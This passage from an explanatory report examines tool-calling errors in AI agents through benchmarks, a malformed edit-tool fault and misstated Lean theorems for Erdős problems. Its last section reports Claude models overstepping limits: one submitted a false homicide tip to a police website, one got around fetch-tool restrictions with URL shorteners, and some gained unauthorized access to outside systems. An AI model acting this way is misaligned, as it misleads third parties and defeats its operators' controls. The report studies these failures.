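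The same study reports accuracy as F1 scores, which penalize both missing and surplus items. GPT-4o scored 89.0% for choosing tools and 81.6% when the parameters and their values also had to match, so it lost 11 points on the tools and about 7 more on the arguments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 19 points on the tools and 9 more on the arguments. By this rough measure, choosing tools was the larger problem for both models, although a model that misses a tool also loses the points for that tool's arguments.

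Task length explains part of the result in TerraBench. Tasks average about 61 steps, and the failure labels apply to whole tasks. If one wrong value is enough for a task to get the label, an error rate of 2% per step would affect about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.98⁶¹). In International Tool Calling, by contrast, more than 80% of the tasks need a single tool.

Some of the argument values that TerraBench counts as wrong may also be harmless, because the benchmark compares them with those in one verified run, and a different map area or date range might lead to the same answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest argument accuracy of all the models, 54.1%, but scored only 12.3 out of 100 for its final numbers. GPT-5.5 had an argument accuracy of 39.7% and scored 26.5. Across runs, the accuracy of the final numbers correlated less with argument accuracy (0.19) than with choosing the right tools (0.36).

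Stronger models choose tools better, which leaves arguments as the larger remaining problem. In TerraBench, 27.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks involved a wrong tool, compared with 97.0% for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Wrong argument values were common in every model analyzed.

Agent Seer measures how well a model writes test scenarios. Karumuri and colleagues had one model read a set of tool definitions and write scenarios, each with a request and the calls that should answer it. Another model graded the calls and rated the choice of tools perfect in 77% of records and the arguments perfect in 42%. Because the first model wrote both the request and the calls, it could fit the request to the tools it had in mind, so it had less chance to overlook one than an agent facing somebody else's request. The result shows that plausible argument values are hard to write, but not how often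 agents get them wrong.

Across the seven sets of tool definitions, scores were lower where each tool had more parameters (a correlation of −0.60) and higher where there were more tools (0.40). Seven sets are too few to settle this, but the pattern for parameters also held, more weakly, across 222 individual tools. The version-control program Git had the lowest score, and its tools have 11.2 parameters on average. Several of them share a parameter named `ref`, which means a starting point in one tool, something to compare against in another and an object to display in a third. A schema that only requires a string accepts a value meant for any of these uses.

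### When the label reflects the test

One label can cover errors that need different remedies. ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark, sorts tool-use errors into seven types, which Albayaydh and colleagues list. Schema enforcement can block four of them: invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. It usually cannot block the other three, which are too few calls, repeated calls and wrong argument values.

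Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed more than sixty such categories and grouped them into six clusters. They put ToolScan's invented function names in the same cluster as BFCL's wrong numbers of calls, because both concern identifying the right tools. This is reasonable for a general survey, but a tool-only system needs to separate the two, because software can eliminate invented function names but not wrong numbers of calls.

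Strict matching can also count an acceptable call as an argument error. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model to call tools. They counted a call as correct only if its name and every argument matched the reference. They ignored differences in capitalization, spacing, and date and number formats, but not in wording.

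A model trained only on English examples named the right function in 99% of the cases that needed one, in both English and Arabic. All the arguments matched in 90% of the English cases but only 69% of the Arabic ones. Training on Arabic examples instead raised the Arabic figure to 78%, so better training can close part of the gap. Scoring may account for another part, because a model translated the Arabic test data, including the reference answers, and many phrases have more than one good translation.

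One tool in the study answers questions about Islam and has to receive the user's question unchanged. Any rewording counts as a wrong argument, even if the tool would return the same answer. Exact matching makes sense for an order number, but for free text it makes argument errors look more common than they are. A benchmark that checks the outcome would accept a rewording that leads to the same outcome.

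Limits on the agent can distort the labels even more. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested 21 combinations of models and settings on invented office tasks. It kept each task the same and changed one difficulty at a time, such as the number of tools in the prompt. Showing 128 tools instead of 8 lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points.

Most of the loss came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, not from agents getting confused by the longer list of tools. With more tools to consider, some models used up the limit before they made a single call, often while still reasoning. In the six combinations that this affected most, the loss was 43.7 points under the original limit and 2.7 points when the limit was 16 times higher. The limit does not explain every loss, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the longer list even though it almost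 never reached the limit.

The grader checked nine requirements in a fixed order and labeled each failed run with the first one it did not meet. It labeled 849 of the study's 3,725 failures (23%) "selection". Although that label would normally suggest that the agent chose the wrong tool, the agent had made no call in any of these runs, and in 838 of them the token limit had cut it off.

Overall, 91.5% of failures ended when a run hit a limit the researchers set on tokens, calls or turns, or when software stopped a run that could no longer succeed within those limits. Only 5.5% ended in a wrong conclusion. The limits were deliberately tight, and these shares would differ under looser ones.

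A test with chains of tool calls shows how hitting a token limit can look like a loss of ability. The success rate was 91.2% for tasks that needed 2 calls, 87.5% for 6 and 85.0% for 14. If it had kept falling by the same small fraction with each additional call, about 77% of the 30-call tasks would have succeeded. None did, because nearly all exceeded the 128,000-token budget, and no run got further than 23 calls. When a simple program followed the chain and issued most of the calls, the success rate on a separate set of such tasks rose by 96.6 percentage points.

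Xu and colleagues also tested whether the failure records could be used to identify which of three difficulties the researchers had introduced. Each record gave the first unmet requirement and how the run ended. A method that used these records was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a constant guess and 54.8% for a method that used only the number of calls in the run.

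## Failures reported from systems in use

People learn of a failure in a system in use only if software rejects the call or someone notices the result. Whoever reports it can show that the failure is possible and how it happened. But reporters start from a case that went wrong, so they usually can't show how common the failure is. They also can't show how a model answering in prose would have handled the same task, unless someone tried that too.

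### Invented keys in a file edit

Pi is a program that lets a language model read and edit a developer's files. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes a fault in how newer Claude models call its edit tool. The tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with the text to find and the text to put in its place. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added another key, as in this invented example:

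```
{
  "path": "prices.py",
  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "shipping = 10",
     "newText": "shipping = 12",
     "requireUnique": true}
  ]
}
```

Ronacher saw many such keys, including `type`, `matchCase`, `notes` and `cost`. In the invalid calls he inspected, both real fields were correct to the byte. Pi rejected these calls because of the extra key and asked the model to try again, so a malformed call could not change a file. Ray's calendar calls, by contrast, satisfied the schema but booked the wrong duration.

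Older Claude models did not invent keys, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tested. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the fault. Ronacher reproduced it only with another user's transcripts, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures in his runs.

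If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, an edit would take 1.25 attempts on average, and three failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. But retries within a session are probably not independent, because the fault depends on the history. The 20% also doesn't estimate the failure rate for Pi's users in general, because Ronacher chose a session known to show the fault.

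Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trained the newer models in a client that tolerates such mistakes. He read the compressed code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and found that it accepts alternative parameter names, converts types, retries malformed calls and silently drops unknown keys. If training used a similar client, a slightly malformed call could still complete the task and earn the reward, so training would do little to stop the model from adding keys.

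The hypothesis could also explain why the keys vary. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat list of parameters, including an optional flag for replacing every occurrence. A model used to that tool might expect room for one more field. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model would make up a new name each time.

The code Ronacher read supports the claim that the client is forgiving, but it does not show how Anthropic trained the models, and he cites no explanation from the company. Willison (2026), commenting on the post, also treats Ronacher's explanation as a theory. The success of strict mode doesn't test that theory, because strict mode blocks unlisted keys whatever their cause.

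Willison asks whether programs such as Pi should offer several edit tools and use whichever suits the model, since OpenAI also trains its models on a particular edit format. This would extend Lee and colleagues' renaming method from a tool's name to its whole design.

A client that drops unknown keys avoids the retries but can hide a semantic error. Suppose the shop's model adds `"currency": "EUR"` to a refund of 12. If the code drops the key, it refunds $12 instead of €12 and returns no error. The extra keys in Ronacher's cases seem to have been noise that could be dropped harmlessly, but software cannot distinguish such keys from ones that matter. Rejecting the call requires another attempt and keeps the mistake visible. Ronacher had been wary of strict mode because it can lower quality, but this case made him much more favorable to it.

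### Accepted proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks proofs, but it cannot check whether a statement matches the intended problem. Many of the statements that AI provers now attempt come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection that Google DeepMind maintains. It holds 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research conjectures. A large share come from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. People wrote the early statements by hand, and most recent contributors use AI tools, so a misstated theorem may be a person's error rather than a model's.

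The mathematician John Carlos Baez reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for Erdős Problem 480 that relied on a mistake in the problem's formalization.

An error in Problem 707 would have reversed the answer. The problem concerns two kinds of sets:

- In a Sidon set, no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2.
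- In a perfect difference set modulo *v*, the differences, counted as on a clock with *v* hours, give every number from 1 to *v* − 1 exactly once. {1, 2, 4} is such a set modulo 7. Its differences are 1, 2 and 3 in one direction and 6, 5 and 4 in the other.

Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is part of some perfect difference set, and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is not part of any. They then learned that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

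The Google DeepMind collection already contained a Lean version of Erdős's conjecture, but it accidentally allowed *v* = 0. In Lean, the integers modulo 0 are the ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap around. Adding numbers forever to supply each missing difference then turns any finite Sidon set into a perfect difference set. The Lean statement was therefore true and fairly easy to prove. A prover could have produced a valid proof of it that seemed to confirm the false conjecture.

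Alexeev and Mixon found the error by comparing the formal statement with the mathematics before relying on it. ChatGPT had written nearly all of their proof, which is over 6,000 lines long, and they trusted Lean to check it. Lean cannot check whether the statement matches the mathematics, but the statement is only a few lines long. They added the missing condition *v* ≠ 0 and tested their definitions by having Lean prove some extra facts, such as that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. That fact also holds for *v* = 0, so proving it would not have revealed the missing condition.

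A prover can also settle a reasonable reading of a problem that isn't the intended one. Problem 728 was vaguely worded, and the first formal proof settled one version of it. Users of the website that catalogs Erdős's problems then identified the version he had probably meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on January 6, 2026.

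In Problem 124, the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the result also held without it. But a proof that relied on it would have looked equally valid.

### How reviewers find misstatements

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 misstatements. As the examples below show, a wrong statement that Lean accepts can differ only slightly from the intended one.

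| Source of the error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation leaves out or changes part of the text | 140 | A missing hypothesis made a conjecture easy to disprove |
| Translator misjudges how Lean defines something | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term, so no polynomial qualified |
| Text leaves a convention unstated | 23 | The question was meant only for sufficiently large numbers |
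| Text misreports an earlier paper | 15 | One paper had "at most" where a later one implied "exactly" |
| Lean reads the notation differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket asked whether a ratio is infinite, not whether it grows without bound |
| Text contains a mathematical mistake | 1 | The original wording of Problem 728 |

Errors of translation (the first, second and fifth rows) account for 252 of the 291, or 87%. In the other 39, the translator worked from a text that was incomplete or wrong. The total depends on how hard people have looked, so 291 out of 7,559 is not an error rate.

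An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements comes closer to giving an error rate. It found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the original, and four were impossible to prove. Only the remaining three were weaker than the original, so a prover could receive credit for proving less than the source asks. An unprovable statement wastes effort but produces no false success. The set contains no open conjectures, and a third of it is small test statements, so the rate among open problems may differ.

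Provers have become one of the main ways to find these errors. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the collection to try to prove or disprove each statement. When they inspect its successes, they mostly find misstatements. An unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement. This method works best on errors that make a statement easy to settle. A wrong statement that is as hard as the right one can go undetected, as seven of those in the audit might have.

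The project now combines several checks:

- People with expertise in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review every contribution.
- AlphaProof attempts new submissions before the maintainers accept them.
- Contributors are expected to accompany a new definition with small test statements, of which the collection has 2,144.
- A person inspects any claimed solution to an open conjecture, to check that it settles the intended problem.

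Other projects also have a person do this check. For the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the second author compared each machine-written statement with the original problem. Review can still miss errors. *h1* (2026), which describes another prover, lists eight results on statements from the Google DeepMind collection, but the team had to repair two of the statements first. One of them used a property of a graph instead of the same property of its complement, the graph that has edges exactly where the first has none.

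Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also prevents the prover from adjusting the problem to suit its solution. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement already in the collection, with only technical changes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its own translation.

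In another case, formal checking removed a reasoning error that had survived in prose. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that ChatGPT drafted a proof containing a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but did not. The human authors missed the gap. Working from the draft, Aristotle produced a formal proof that used a different function, and the authors discovered the change only when they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language.

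*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a larger test of AI solutions to Erdős problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 judged solutions were "meaningfully correct", and presents complete Lean proofs as the remedy. But the trivial proof of Problem 480 was also formal, so such proofs can prevent only the failures caused by faulty reasoning.

### A false tip on a police website

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The agents had open web access, so these cases do not directly test the tool-only design. But a web form works much like a typed tool, because it has named fields and accepts any input that fits them.

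The best-known submission went to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a murder. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to the police. They learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

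The form accepted the submission, as it would any visitor's text. The model claimed knowledge it did not have. In the shop's terms, the main fault was in tool choice, because no wording would have made it right to send a tip. The instructions contributed, since sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page that collects them. A typed `submit_form(url, fields)` tool would have allowed the same mistake. A tool that only reads pages would have prevented it, but would also have ruled out any task that requires sending a form.

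Another of the four behaviors did involve a restricted tool. Claude got around limits in its fetch tool by using URL shortening services, which give a long web address a short alias. A check on the address in the call would cover only the alias, which can be valid. If the limit concerned which sites the model may visit, the code would also have to check the address where the request ends up.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviors as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. It reports minimal real-world impact and says it is changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. To protect the organizations involved, it withholds their names and some details, so in most cases outsiders cannot work out exactly which call went wrong.

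Sometimes the false information comes from the people who set up the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A command appropriate in a simulation could therefore harm real systems. No check on the command's form could have detected this, but cutting the network connection would have prevented the harm.

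### Counting failures in use

Software can count the calls it rejects. Ronacher found that Claude Code looks for call markup that has leaked into the model's visible text, records when this happens and makes the model try again, so the operator can measure how often the fault occurs. A well-formed call with false content leaves no comparable record, so somebody has to search for it.

Anthropic searched for security incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three. That scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and a later check of those found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations and training environments. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found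 the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because in most of the added transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system. Neither rate is an estimate of how often models make harmful calls for customers. Both depend on which incidents the search could detect, and a refund issued for the wrong reason would look like any other refund.

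The shop could estimate its own error rate by having staff compare a random sample of accepted refunds with the customers' messages and, where possible, the returned goods. If staff checked 300 refunds and found none wrong, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).
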